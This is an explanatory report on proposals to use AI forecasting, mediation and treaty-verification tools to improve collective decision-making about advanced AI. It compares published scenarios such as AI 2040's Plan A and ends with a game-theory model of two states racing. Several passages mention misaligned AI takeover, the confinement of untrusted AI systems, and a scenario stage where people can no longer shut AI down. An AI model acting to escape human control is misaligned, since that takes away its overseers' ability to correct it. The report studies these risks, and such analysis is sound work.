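# AI tools for collective judgement and cooperation as a route to a good outcome from advanced AI

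## What is the proposed route, and where did the idea come from?

Several writers on AI risk argue that AI could do most for a good outcome by improving how people make decisions together. They propose AI tools that would help societies anticipate developments, deliberate about them, make agreements and check that others keep them. With better judgement, people would then decide how fast and under what conditions to build more powerful AI, and whether to build some kinds at all. Supporters use various names for the idea or parts of it, including "AI for epistemics", "AI tools for existential security" and "a more sensible world". This report calls the whole idea the collective-judgement route.

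Suppose two governments, each with a leading AI industry, would slow down if the other did, but neither wants to do so alone. Without new tools, their ministers work from conflicting expert opinion about the danger, negotiate through a few overworked diplomats, and have little means of checking what happens inside the other side's data centres. On the collective-judgement route, forecasting systems with good track records give both governments an estimate of what will probably happen if the race continues, and if it pauses for a year. Each side tells an AI mediator in confidence what terms it could accept, and the mediator searches for terms that suit both. An AI inspector reads sensitive records and reports only whether their owner is complying. The two governments still make the decision and may choose to carry on, but they would no longer be racing just because they had misread the danger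 or had no way to trust each other.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all mental work. An existential risk is one that threatens human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Collective epistemics is how well a society finds out what is true, spreads it and uses it in decisions. A country can have excellent virologists but poor collective epistemics if what the virologists know never reaches government ministers. The related philosophical field of social epistemology includes the pursuit of truth by groups, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Epistemology*. Coordination means people, firms or states reaching and keeping arrangements that each prefers to acting alone.

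### Safe AI first, or better decisions first?

A more familiar plan for advanced AI works in the opposite order, first aligning a very powerful system and then letting it sort out politics and everything else. In *Could AI Drive Transformative Social Progress?*, Parson, Lempert and colleagues (2019) describe alignment research as an attempt to build good aims and prudence into the machine itself. If it succeeded, which they call "a huge assumption", they say it would take worries about extreme AI out of the social and political domains entirely.

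A milder version of the argument is that there is little point in working on treaties or the moral status of digital minds now, because AI will soon do such thinking better than we can. Finnveden (2024), in *Project ideas*, a list of things to work on in case transformative AI arrives within ten years or so, counts this among the best arguments for leaving those questions alone. He replies that it is unclear whether AI will become good at analysing a given problem before or after it becomes capable of causing it. For example, a system that can design a pathogen might arrive a year before one that can give sound advice on how to control such systems. He therefore wants to speed up the advisory abilities relative to the dangerous ones.

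The proposed route reverses that order by using near-term AI to improve knowledge and politics before deciding about powerful AI. Alignment is still necessary, since a dishonest adviser is worse than none, and Finnveden grants that trustworthy AI advice will in some cases require significant progress on alignment. But this route requires less at the start, because an AI system that reports accurately on a treaty is easier to build than a superintelligence fit to run the world.

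Finnveden gave his main reason for optimism in *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), an essay for Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI. Hardly anyone in power wants AI to take over or humanity to die out, so he thinks most of the risk comes from "unforced errors", in which people press ahead because they underestimate the danger. His own probability of AI takeover would more than halve if he expected people to hold reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about the risk. Much of the case rests on this view, which is one researcher's judgement and has not been measured. The proposal also includes coordination because leaders who fully understood the danger might still race out of fear of each other, and better knowledge alone would then change little. In 2025, Raymond Douglas took up the larger question of whether enough knowledge and coordination would let a society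 avoid catastrophe.

### How the idea developed

The 2019 paper by Parson and colleagues came out of a working group and appeared in a UCLA series. The group had noticed that people who predict AI dystopias often explain in detail how they would come about, while people who predict huge benefits rarely do, and it tried to be equally specific about a good outcome. It imagined personal AI agents that inform their users, bargain for them and advise them on political participation. It also imagined AI mediating debate among citizens, activists and parties, with rules that give a wider audience to those who argue civilly and reward outrage less. Citizens might set the aims of an administrative AI, watch the results and adjust. All of this depended on agents serving their users' interests rather than their makers', a condition that the group thought existing commercial systems did not meet.

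They were asking whether AI could deliver both liberty and equality, however, not how to survive superintelligence, and they focused on the period in which AI stays, at least formally, under human control. Wei Dai's "interim quality-of-life improver", a type in his classification of AI safety success stories from the same year, may also be related. The later writers on AI risk seem to have reached the idea independently. Finnveden omits the 2019 paper from his list of earlier work, which he calls incomplete, and credits many of his ideas to the researcher Carl Shulman.

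Finnveden argues that AI could change how a society reasons as well as how fast it finds information. People who investigate a contested question often have a career, a party or a reputation at stake, and developers may be able to build AI systems whose honesty outsiders can rely on far more. AI would also make research much less expensive. Societies already converge on questions where the evidence is overwhelming, and a great deal of competent, inexpensive research could produce such evidence on harder questions. Finally, developers can test an AI system's reasoning by training it only on material from before a certain date and asking it what happened next. Historians can't be tested this way because they already know what happened. Enough trials would show which habits of reasoning tend to reach the right answer, and people could then use those habits on questions whose answers are not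 known.

He also lists possible harms. AI may become much better than people at persuasion, whether or not the message is true. Some people may ask their assistants to shield them from views they now find repugnant, and so never discover that they were wrong. And once AI makes all the decisions that matter, people can believe what they like without losing influence, which removes one of the old incentives for believing true things.

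Shulman gave the longest account in a 2024 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers. Governing is largely mental work, he observed: journalists, scientists, officials and voters all perform cognitive tasks, where AI should make the most difference. His worked example is COVID-19. Experts already knew that a pandemic on this scale was possible, and since the damage came to more than $10 trillion, he reckons that prevention was worth tens of billions of dollars a year, perhaps $100 billion. He then goes through the points at which trusted AI advice might have altered events:

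- A local official in Wuhan has reason to play down bad news. An adviser that his superiors also trust gives him cover for acting on it.
- In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control blocked other people's tests while it botched its own. An adviser could have shown the president what the delay would cost, his chances of re-election included.
- Politicians hesitated to spend heavily on unproven vaccines, because they feared blame for a failure more than they valued the lives that success would save. If everyone can read the adviser's forecast, ignoring it becomes the choice that attracts blame.

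In several of these cases, somebody already had the right answer but couldn't get others to act on it, so the adviser contributes credibility as much as intelligence. But the example relies on hindsight, and an adviser in January 2020 would have had to pick out the right experts without it.

The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, raised three doubts. Answering some social questions may require experiments that nobody can run. People may distrust even an adviser with a superb record. And politics is a contest for power, so an opposition party might ask its own AI how to delay the vaccine. Shulman answered that some people forecast better than others, which shows there is a skill to improve. He said leaders can act on advice from systems that their own allies have built or audited, without waiting for the public to agree. He also argued that sabotage helps the opposition only while voters blame the wrong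 party, and that if even 5% of voters switched their votes in response to reliable assessments, the political effect could be enormous. I find this last reply the least convincing, because it assumes the tools have already reached the voters a saboteur hopes to fool.

Shulman thinks opponents could come to rely on the same facts without trusting the same company. Left-wing and right-wing computer scientists could each train a model for predictive accuracy, examine its inner workings, and find that the models give the same answers, much as geologists of every religion agree about the age of the dinosaurs. He thinks this would be fairly easy once the technology is mature but hard at the start, when one country leads. The country behind cannot check the leader's system, and the leader will not hand over what gives it bargaining power. The two governments in the example above could easily be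 in that position, and he thinks an international deal on the pace of AI may be the best outcome when AI is automating AI research. He expects AI to make public reasoning either much better or much worse, and his best guess is strongly for better, though people can also use cheap mental labour to build elaborate propaganda for positions that few experts would defend.

Finnveden's August 2024 essay for Forethought added a distinction between understanding and building. Understanding includes forecasting, policy work, geopolitical strategy and philosophy, while building includes coding, AI research, biology and robotics. Feedback usually comes faster in building, because it is soon clear whether a program runs, whereas a strategic judgement may take years to prove wrong and political bias can distort it in the meantime. He suspects, but isn't confident, that the world is safer if understanding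 advances ahead of building.

### The 2025 paper and its applications

In March 2025, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt turned these arguments into a programme of work in Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security*. They argue that people facing a danger have to identify it, coordinate on a strategy and carry that strategy out, and they sort useful AI applications by which of these steps each one helps with.

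Their epistemic cluster of applications is meant to help with the identifying step. Forecasting tools would help people prepare for new technologies and their strategic consequences, and a system with a good enough track record could bring different parties' expectations into agreement. They use "AI for collective epistemics" more narrowly than the general term, to mean fact-checking and rating other AI systems for truthfulness, so that misplaced trust does not break down cooperation. They also include AI for philosophy, which might help people avoid subtle but catastrophic moral errors, and they worry that a superintelligence with poor philosophical foundations could go wrong in its own ways.

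The coordination-enabling cluster deals with cases where everyone would gain from an arrangement but the parties can't reach it. Negotiations often miss the best available deal because time is short, there are many parties, or each side is hiding what it wants. Automated negotiation tools could consider more proposals than human diplomats can, and could process private information without passing it on. Treaty verification tools are for agreements that every party would accept if it could trust the others to comply. For instance, an AI arms inspector might see secrets without leaking them. Structured transparency reveals one agreed fact while keeping the underlying information private. Such monitoring might establish, without the usual intrusions of surveillance, that nobody is building an extremely destructive weapon.

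The paper warns that better coordination could help a small clique gain power and hold it against everyone else. Tools for making binding commitments could also set off a race to extort others with credible threats, or lock in humanity's choices before it is wise enough to make them.

The paper also has a risk-targeted cluster: automated research into AI safety, better information security, and monitoring for pandemic pathogens. These may matter just as much, but they are not part of the collective-judgement route because they address a hazard directly without improving people's ability to make decisions. 80,000 Hours' *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, a career guide that draws heavily on the paper, separates them for the same reason. Automated alignment research fits better in the align-first plan. The categories overlap somewhat, since good information security would slow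 the spread of powerful models and so make it easier for states to agree not to race.

Supporters differ on how many people should switch to this work. Forethought suggested that around 30% of people working on existential risk should already be focusing on such applications, across all clusters combined. 80,000 Hours called the area immature in its career guide and proposed that a few hundred people work on decision-making tools.

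The newest general statement is Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026). It regroups the tools and adds personal ones, such as software that warns users before they do something regrettable. It makes the fairly modest claim that people in the more sensible world might still fail, but because the problem was too hard and not because they had stumbled into it. Its companion, *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, goes further and describes the benefits of better coordination as perhaps "close to necessary" for a safe transition, because competition otherwise pushes developers to race. It also lists collusion between AI companies and coup plotting among the possible uses. Published scenarios, including AI 2040, now rely on such tools.

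### What each tool supplies to a decision

Forecasting, deliberation, negotiation and verification recur throughout these proposals. Forecasting estimates what each option would lead to. For the two governments, it would estimate the likely results of racing and of slowing down, and the estimate is most useful if both believe it.

Deliberation is structured discussion in which people exchange reasons before a group decides. It shows what the group wants and where it is divided. The 2025 paper has no separate entry for it, but Forethought's coordination sketches list it first, as "fast facilitation". An AI system interviews between 3 and 300 people in private, maps where they agree and disagree, proposes a statement or a next step, and revises it in response to their objections. A government that has done something similar on a larger scale knows what its public would accept before it negotiates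 with a rival.

In the same sketches, the parties negotiate terms through AI delegates. Each delegate learns its party's preferences, and the delegates talk through a neutral mediator that can keep secrets. However the system is engineered, a party will sometimes be able to gain by misleading the mediator, so designers can only try to make such opportunities rare or hard to spot.

Verification gives each side reason to believe that the other is keeping its word. The political scientist James Fearon, whom 80,000 Hours cites, argues that leaders often go to war when a less destructive settlement exists because they have trouble sharing information or making reliable commitments. Mediators help with sharing information, and inspectors help make commitments reliable. Forethought also suggests that sufficiently robust AI systems might enforce some treaty provisions themselves. Agreeing to this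 would be a considerably bigger step for a government than accepting an inspector, because people would be handing some control to the AI systems.

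## What happens in the published scenarios that rely on these tools?

The most detailed of the published scenarios is *AI 2040: Plan A*, released in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, an American nonprofit known for *AI 2027*, a forecast in which the United States and China race each other towards superintelligence. Plan A is a recommendation, subtitled "The least bad plan we currently know of". It starts with much the same race, supposes that the American government responds well, and follows the consequences year by year. Superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. According to Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, a guide for business readers, the project wrote a story because it thinks most AI policy proposals don't hold up once somebody tries to describe in detail how they would succeed. A sympathetic review, *Plan A by AI 2040*, placed the result halfway between a science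 fiction story and a proposed treaty.

Other writers have described, with far less plot and no dates, good outcomes that depend on similar tools. They disagree about whether the tools would bring about cooperation or governments would have to cooperate before the tools could help much.

### A treaty in 2029, superintelligence in 2040

In Hamamoto's outline, the American government is slow to react at first. Congress passes a transparency law in 2027 that changes little. By 2028 AI is the biggest issue in the presidential election, and the data centres under construction cost twice as much as the US military budget. In 2029 the president calls for an end to the race and proposes international cooperation, and China accepts.

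*Introducing Plan A* (Scott Alexander, 2026) explains why China might plausibly agree to the plan. (Alexander wrote parts of the scenario but is not one of its six named authors.) In the scenario, Chinese leaders also worry about social disruption and extinction, and because they are losing the race, an enforced tie would suit them. Neither side trusts the other, so each admits the other's inspectors to its data centres. All new training runs stop for the first year, though existing models keep running. By the end of that year, most of the world has joined a group called the Consortium. The smaller countries, which Alexander calls "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers", get a share of the benefits but little say.

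Research restarts in 2030 under new rules. Developers make almost all of their research public, so rivals and outside auditors can see how each leading model was made. AI spreads to dozens of companies in many countries. The Consortium also prefers progress to come from bigger data centres rather than better algorithms, because people can switch off a data centre but can't recall an algorithm once it leaks. The two powers raise a shared ceiling on AI capability at the same pace. Growth still reaches about 50% in 2032.

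In 2035 AI matches the top human experts in every field, and the Consortium stops raising the ceiling on AI capability. Huge numbers of these systems then spend several years on alignment research, closely confined because nobody yet knows how far to trust them. By 2040 regulators are confident enough to loosen the rules. Governments give aligned AI the final say over what Alexander calls the sovereignty layer, which includes nuclear weapons, and people continue to run the policy layer. A president would still make day-to-day decisions, but an AI system would block one who attempted a coup and ordered a nuclear launch. According to Hamamoto, people could no longer shut the AI systems down by this stage. The careful approach to superintelligence then resumes.

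The authors don't ask for a longer halt, mainly because they expect the treaty to break down eventually. Alexander points out that the last of the START nuclear treaties expired in 2026 and that the nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years. Either power might also be secretly training a military AI on hidden chips, and better hardware will in time give many more people access to dangerous AI. Alexander thinks the two governments should get what they want from the deal within a decade or two.

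### Where the tools come into Plan A

Verification tools matter first. Alexander estimates that equipment that shows each side what the other's data centres are doing would take one or two years to get ready, so the governments start with public declarations and human inspectors and install the devices as they go.

In the scenario, AI advisers do most of their work in the 2030s. By then AI can take most white-collar jobs, and the United States responds with a "citizen's dividend" funded by fees on computing power and robots. Hamamoto, who reread the scenario in October 2026 after several revisions, gives the dividend as $45,000 per adult in 2032 and about $1 million in 2035. The United States manages only a weak transparency law in 2027 but agrees to the dividend five years later, so the scenario needs an explanation for where the political will came from.

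The supplement "AI for Epistemics" explains the role of these tools. This report relies on Alexander's summary of it, and he speaks for himself, not for the project. In his summary, today's forecasting tools grow into a wide range of advisers that voters, politicians and journalists use to model the future. Trustworthy AI systems can then state convincingly that a policy will go well, and that the alternative is mass poverty or in some cases doomsday. Alexander calls this the authors' "excuse", and as he tells it the explanation is thin. An adviser can forecast correctly and still lose an argument with people whose jobs or party are at stake. Voters might also have trouble telling a sincere warning of doomsday from very good propaganda.

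Towards the end of the scenario, AI systems begin to enforce agreements as well as give advice. The clearest example is the AI that controls the nuclear weapons. Alexander expects countries, companies or individuals to give their AIs different values, and the AIs to settle the resulting conflicts by bargaining with each other.

Open research is also meant to improve public judgement. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, a reader proposed forbidding researchers to share their discoveries, which would slow progress. One author objected that this would probably make the public worse at assessing the risks of AI and developers' claims about safety. The reader replied that anyone who has considered the danger and still doubts it has already ignored plenty of evidence, and would ignore more. Finnveden hopes that a large amount of inexpensive research could settle contested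 questions, but that depends on most people being more responsive to evidence than this reader believes.

### Does the agreement come before the tools?

Alexander says that America is wise in Plan A "by narrative fiat", while other countries behave as they normally would and try to thwart it when that benefits them. Washington concludes that it has lost control after a run of frightening developments in AI. No forecasting system with a long record persuades the president to make the offer, and no AI mediator finds the terms. Plan A therefore assumes the good judgement that the collective-judgement route expects AI tools to supply.

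Verification is a more mixed case. Neither government would keep to the deal for long without it, but one of the alternative scenarios, in which America chooses differently, suggests that equipment isn't the main obstacle. In Plan C, the leading American company gives up part of its lead to work on safety. The president spends a year in talks with China and others, but the talks fail because China insists on checking compliance itself and the United States won't admit Chinese inspectors. In Plan A, the United States does admit them. Both scenarios start from the same world, and the authors stipulate this difference in willingness.

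This makes it hard to treat Plan A as evidence of what the tools could do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, discusses a related complaint about "selective optimism" from Richard Ngo, who helped improve the plan before its release. Ngo says readers can't easily tell which events the authors are aiming for and which they included for realism. Mowshowitz answers that any story has to choose one path out of many. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's site objected that the scenario seems to assume American leaders will share the AI safety community's view of superintelligence by 2028, and that leaders who really did might simply take over the AI companies.

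The authors consider their starting point unlikely. Hamamoto reports that five of them put the chance of Plan A at 3 to 15%, and the chance of a race at nearly full speed at 25 to 50%. Rodriguez and Cox, in a summary of an 80,000 Hours interview, give 5 to 20% for Plan A or something like it. Eli Lifland, one of the authors, estimates that if the United States attempted each course from early 2029, the chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI would be 72% under Plan A and 25% under the race, though he is "very much not confident" in the precise numbers. If he is roughly right, a tool that made American leaders noticeably more likely to choose Plan A would be very valuable. That seems a better argument for the collective-judgement route than anything the tools do in the scenario.

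Good judgement would also matter during the pause. Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's executive director, puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even if Plan A happens. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute is more pessimistic. In remarks that Mowshowitz quotes, Soares says people who work on alignment with AI help will probably settle on wrong answers and are unlikely to heed the warning signs. He still thinks the attempt could be useful, because it might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to stop altogether.

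### Cooperation that grows out of smaller bargains

The tools are in use from the beginning in *Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing*, which Nora Ammann wrote in 2026 with Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 4.5. In the essay, which she describes as an early draft, she tries to find a path that avoids two opposite failures. In one, a single actor, either a misaligned AI or a small group that controls an AI, gets so far ahead that it can impose its will on everyone else. In the other, nobody dominates, but competition gradually removes everything that doesn't help people compete. Firms and states keep handing a little more control to AI because their rivals are doing the same, and no coalition is strong enough to stop them.

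Her path depends on rapid but fairly continuous progress for at least a few more years, with several leading developers and others close behind. She concedes that her story might not help much if AI suddenly leapt ahead soon. She also believes that existing methods can produce powerful AI systems that are "essentially aligned". This is a large assumption, and Plan A sets aside much of a decade to reach that point.

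The mechanism comes from the work of the economist Ronald Coase. Many deals that would make somebody better off and nobody worse off never happen because they take too much work. People have to find out what is true, work out what they want, agree on terms with others who want something different, and make sure that everybody delivers. Economists call these obstacles transaction costs, and Ammann thinks AI could lower all of them. Prediction markets and shared bodies of knowledge would help establish the facts, and structured reflection would help people clarify their aims. AI delegates would do much of the bargaining, and secure hardware and tamper-evident sensors would show whether the parties had kept their word. One reader pointed out that people who could benefit from a deal may not know about each other, and Ammann agreed that some tool would have to bring them together.

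As bargaining becomes easier, a coalition of people and AI systems makes deals that were previously impractical. It spends some of the gains on defence, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and making software harder to attack, and some on making membership attractive. Outsiders then have more reason to join and less reason to attack, while the surplus pays for better tools. Ammann hopes that eventually even an AI more powerful than any individual human would prefer to join, because the coalition would have a lot to trade and would be hard to fight, and the AI could find more matter and energy elsewhere in the universe if it wanted them.

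All of this requires defence to use few enough resources that some are left for other things. Ammann guesses that it does, but calls this an empirical question and says there may not be much anyone can do if she is wrong. One reader objected that algae spread into contested water as well as open water nearby, and that an AI that copied itself freely might do the same. Another thought that verification could help even where attack takes fewer resources than defence, because a community that can prove its preparations are purely defensive can make more of them without alarming its neighbours.

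Easier bargaining also doesn't even out what people start with. Ammann imagines that Alice has two units of wealth and Bob has one, and that everything doubles each year, so Bob always has what Alice had a year earlier. She thinks this may be acceptable. But it depends on their wealth growing at the same rate. In an example from Alexander's account of Plan A, the American economy grows by 150% a year and the Chinese economy by 100%. The ratio of America's economy to China's would then grow about ninefold in ten years, and America could easily crush China. Plan A's governments deal with this by restricting the fastest growth to zones that all parties monitor. Ammann's coalition would need a similar arrangement, and its weaker members would have little power to insist on one.

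She doesn't say who would form the first coalition or what its first deal would be, so her path is hard to test the way the AI Futures Project tried to test its own.

### Gaining the ability to steer

*The Choice Transition*, an essay that grew out of a 2022 residency on AI futures, describes a condition such a coalition might be trying to reach. Physics, biological evolution and most of cultural evolution shaped the world without foresight. People can plan, and have eradicated smallpox and founded the United Nations, but their largest projects still have important consequences that nobody expected. Markets and arms races also produce results that hardly anyone would choose, such as factory farming. A choice transition would occur when some person, group or coalition could anticipate new forces that would shape the world and decide which to allow. That actor would need enough power, foresight,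 concern for the long term and the ability to coordinate. The change would probably be permanent, since the actor could stop anything from displacing it.

AI could supply some of the missing foresight and coordination. The essay's negotiation tools resemble those in Forethought's sketches. The essay adds that two parties could create AI negotiators for a single deal and delete them afterwards, so that neither side's secrets leaked.

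The essay also describes ways in which AI could produce a bad transition, or none at all. Automation would weaken workers' economic leverage, which has been one of the pressures for democracy. A small group could use AI to run a large domain without relying on deputies it didn't fully trust. Competition between highly optimised AI businesses might leave little room for deliberate choice, which resembles the erosion Ammann fears. Tools for finding out what voters want could also centralise power, because people might give their leaders far more of it if they were confident those leaders would follow their wishes.

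The essay recommends completing a human-led transition before facing the hardest parts of alignment. It argues that most of the danger comes midway through an intelligence explosion, in which AI research speeds itself up. People might have strong tools for foresight and negotiation before then, and a broad coalition could use them to take charge before any single actor did. The essay says this probably isn't feasible today but may become so. In a later review of *The Choice Transition*, one of its writers said that the idea had influenced their thinking about the value of speeding up such tools.

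The concept applies whoever ends up in control, whether a democratic world republic or an immortal dictator, so better foresight and coordination could help either. One reader thought the essay understated the difficulty, because lasting control of this kind would mean controlling all competition for ever, even within the decision-making of whoever was in charge.

### Tools in place of general AI

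In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep The Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre proposes closing the "Gates" to the most dangerous AI by having governments forbid systems that are highly autonomous, highly general and highly capable all at once. Systems that lack at least one of these properties could remain in use as tools under human control. AlphaGo, for example, plays Go better than any person but can do nothing else. Aguirre thinks such tools could provide almost everything people want from AI, although cures for disease would take longer, which he considers a real drawback. He would have humanity wait to build superintelligence until somebody can guarantee that it is safe. He describes the contest between America and China before then as "a race to determine which nation superintelligence gets first".

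With the Gates closed, AI would help repair institutions it has tended to damage so far. Some systems would trace a claim from the raw data to the conclusion, so that people could see what supports it. Others would look for solutions to problems such as antibiotic resistance, where whoever acts first is at a disadvantage. Residents might "talk to a city" through a system that combines the views of millions of people, and a neutral AI might mediate between groups that misunderstand each other. Aguirre also wants everyone to have an AI assistant with a legal or professional duty to put its user's interests ahead of those of the company that provides it.

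He says current AI can already do the dialogue and mediation work, but that the market won't produce the tools by itself. If he is right about what current AI can do, the tools might help governments agree to close the Gates. That is by far the hardest step, and the chapter mostly takes it as given.

There is also a technical problem, which Aguirre acknowledges in a footnote. Pushing hard on any one of autonomy, generality and capability tends to increase the other two. An AI delegate that could negotiate an arms treaty would need wide knowledge, great skill and some freedom to act for its government, so it would come close to the combination he wants to forbid. He proposes building larger systems out of limited parts, in a way that lets people follow what the systems are doing. Nobody has yet shown that a delegate built this way would be good enough to negotiate a treaty.

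### How the scenarios compare

Ammann's scenario is the only one in which the tools clearly start the change. Plan A and *Keep the Future Human* require a major political agreement before most of the tools arrive, and *The Choice Transition* largely does not specify the order of events.

| Scenario | What starts the change | Which tools matter | Coordination assumed at the outset | Is superintelligence built? | Who holds power at the end |
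|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, Plan A | Alarm in Washington, followed by an American offer to China in 2029 | Verification for the treaty; forecasters and advisers for later reforms | Very high: a wise American government and a willing China | Yes, in 2040 | People run policy; aligned AI has the final say over nuclear weapons |
| Ammann | Lower costs of reaching and keeping agreements | Shared knowledge, aids to reflection, AI delegates, trusted sensors and hardware | Low: several competing actors, with no single one dominant | Not specified; the coalition expects AIs more powerful than any individual human | A broad coalition of people and AI systems |
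| *The Choice Transition* | Gains in foresight and coordination, or a concentration of power | Forecasting, AI negotiators and inspectors | Low today; a broad coalition has to form before any single actor takes control | Not specified | Ideally a broad coalition, but possibly a dictator or an AI |
| Keep The Future Human | Governments forbid AI that is autonomous, general and highly capable | Tracing of evidence, mediation, public dialogue, loyal assistants | Very high: governments agree on the ban and enforce it | Not unless somebody can guarantee its safety | People and their institutions, with AI as a tool |

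## Would better judgement and cooperation be enough to avoid catastrophe?

All of these scenarios assume that a society that understood its situation and could keep its agreements would probably come through safely. Raymond Douglas, a researcher who studies how society will work once AI is everywhere, argued for this directly in July 2025. His argument, in *‘AI for societal uplift’ as a path to victory* (2025), has four steps:

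1. Almost nobody wants the world to end.
2. If people nevertheless bring about a catastrophe, it will be because they didn't know enough, couldn't act together, or couldn't steer their institutions.
3. There is some level of knowledge, coordination and institutional steering, possibly a very high one, above which a society can largely remove the existential risks it creates, perhaps for ever. This is the threshold claim.
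4. As AI becomes more dangerous it will also make radical improvements in all of these abilities possible, and so can carry society towards the threshold.

Institutional steering means keeping governments, companies and agencies working towards what people want from them. Steering has failed when a regulator knows about a danger and has the power to act, but serves the industry it regulates. Douglas concludes that a massive improvement in collective reasoning and coordination should be a core strategy against existential risk, and plausibly a higher priority than technical alignment. A society that improved these enough could put off the alignment problem for as long as it needed to.

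The threshold claim develops the idea of a lasting choice transition, from a 2024 essay by Douglas and Owen Cotton-Barratt. Douglas warns in a footnote that a dictatorship or a misaligned AI could also make the world orderly enough not to destroy itself, so the hard part is achieving that order while staying attached to what is good.

The first two steps imply only that a society with no such failures would be safe. The threshold claim is stronger, because it holds that a society could be safe without being perfect, at a level people could reach. That needs its own support, and Douglas gives little. He proposes serious work to find out what a capable enough society would look like and whether one is feasible.

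The fourth step is a bet on technology, and one reader of the post thought the internet was a discouraging precedent, because in 1980 it would have seemed an obviously bigger help to coordination and sensible decisions than language models do today, and it didn't turn out that way. Another reader, online since the early 1990s, remembered the internet as surprisingly cooperative until companies began tuning their sites for engagement. Douglas expects AI to make matters both better and worse by default, but he sees some advantages over the internet: the average head of a leading AI company is at least somewhat worried about causing extinction, few people control the technology, and much of the benefit would come from informing a small number of powerful people.

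### A race between two states

An invented example helps to separate the effects of better knowledge from those of better coordination. Two states, each with a leading AI industry, choose whether to race or pause. If both pause, each gets 5. If there is no catastrophe, a state that races alone gets 10 and the other gets 2, while two states that race get 6 each. Any race, even by one state, ends in catastrophe with probability *p*, and then everyone gets 0. The expected payoffs from a race are therefore 10, 2 and 6 multiplied by 1 − *p*.

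| What happens | Value to the state | *p* = 10% | *p* = 30% | *p* = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| It races, the other pauses | 10(1 − *p*) | 9 | 7 | 4 |
| Both race | 6(1 − *p*) | 5.4 | 4.2 | 2.4 |
| It pauses, the other races | 2(1 − *p*) | 1.8 | 1.4 | 0.8 |

A state that expects its rival to race should race too, whatever *p* is, since 6(1 − *p*) is always more than 2(1 − *p*). If it expects its rival to pause, it gains by racing when *p* is below 1/2, since 10(1 − *p*) is then more than 5. Both states prefer a joint race to a joint pause when *p* is below 1/6, since 6(1 − *p*) is then more than 5.

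Below 1/6, both states want the race, so there is no misunderstanding to clear up. Between 1/6 and 1/2, they face a prisoner's dilemma: each does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer a mutual pause to the race they end up in. Above 1/2, they are in an assurance game, where each prefers to pause if and only if it expects the other to pause. A mutual pause is then stable, but so is a mutual race, because neither state gains by pausing alone.

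Learning *p* can change which game the states are in. Suppose both governments think that *p* is either 10% or 70%, with equal chances. Until they find out which, they should act as if it were 40%, which leaves them in the prisoner's dilemma. A forecasting system that identified the correct value, and that both governments believed, would get them out of the dilemma in either case. If *p* were 70%, both would be willing to pause given some assurance. If it were 10%, both would race and feel justified in doing so.

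But knowing *p* doesn't assure either government that the other will pause. Governments that learn that *p* is 30% rather than 10% know that their race is a mistake, but they race anyway. Even when *p* is 60%, a state should pause only if it is at least 62% confident that its rival will. At 80%, it needs only 21% confidence, so a convincing warning reduces how much trust the two sides need, but it has to convince both of them. A government that thinks *p* is 30% will race whatever its rival does, and a rival that thinks *p* is 60% will also race if it knows this.

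Inspection can change the best choice in the prisoner's dilemma. When *p* is 30%, a state that cheats on a pause gets 7 if nobody notices, but only 4.2 if its rival finds out in time to join the race. Cheating becomes worse than keeping to the pause once the chance of detection passes about 71%. When *p* is 40%, that threshold falls to about 42%. If both governments believe the race is more dangerous, less reliable inspection is enough to deter cheating.

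The boundaries at 1/6 and 1/2 depend on the invented payoffs and aren't estimates of real thresholds. The example scores catastrophe at 0, only a little worse than being left behind, and many people would put human extinction much lower. If catastrophe were scored at −100, the states would want a joint race only when *p* was below about 0.9%, and the prisoner's dilemma would end at about 4.5%. The example also assumes that one state racing alone is as dangerous as two racing together. If a lone racer could be more careful, and ran a 10% risk where a joint race ran 80%, its rival would do better to hold back (an expected payoff of 1.8) than to join in (1.2).

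Still, the case where *p* is 10% is a problem for the threshold claim. In that case, two perfectly informed governments that could easily reach agreements would choose a 10% chance of catastrophe on behalf of many people who had no say. Whether knowledge and coordination remove a risk depends on what the decision-makers want and on whether everyone exposed to the risk is included in the decision.

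### Why rational states fight

Political scientists have a version of the same puzzle. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argues that because war is costly, there should nearly always be a settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100 to each, the first would win a war 60% of the time, and fighting would cost each side 10. War is then worth 50 to the first state and 30 to the second, so both would do better with any division that gives the first state between 50 and 70. Fearon asks what stops rational leaders from finding such a division or keeping to it.

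One cause of war is private information that a side has reason to misrepresent. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his chances at fifty-fifty. Japan had the better intelligence service and knew how far its army had improved. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japan if it told them this, and explaining how it planned to win might have spoiled the plan. Historians mostly agree that Japan would have compromised if Russia had been willing to.

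A forecasting system that used only public information might well have made this worse, since most European observers also expected Russia to win. A system that both governments trusted with their secrets, and that reported only the odds, could have helped. AI mediators and structured transparency are attempts to build such a system, although a state would still have reasons to mislead a mediator.

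The same difficulty affects AI. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, which applies Fearon's theory to superintelligence, argues that satellites can show roughly how much computing power a rival has, but that it is far harder to tell from outside which algorithms the rival is running or how capable its systems are. The essay argues that more openness would probably reduce the risk of war overall, though a country might learn something about its rival's AI that alarms it into attacking.

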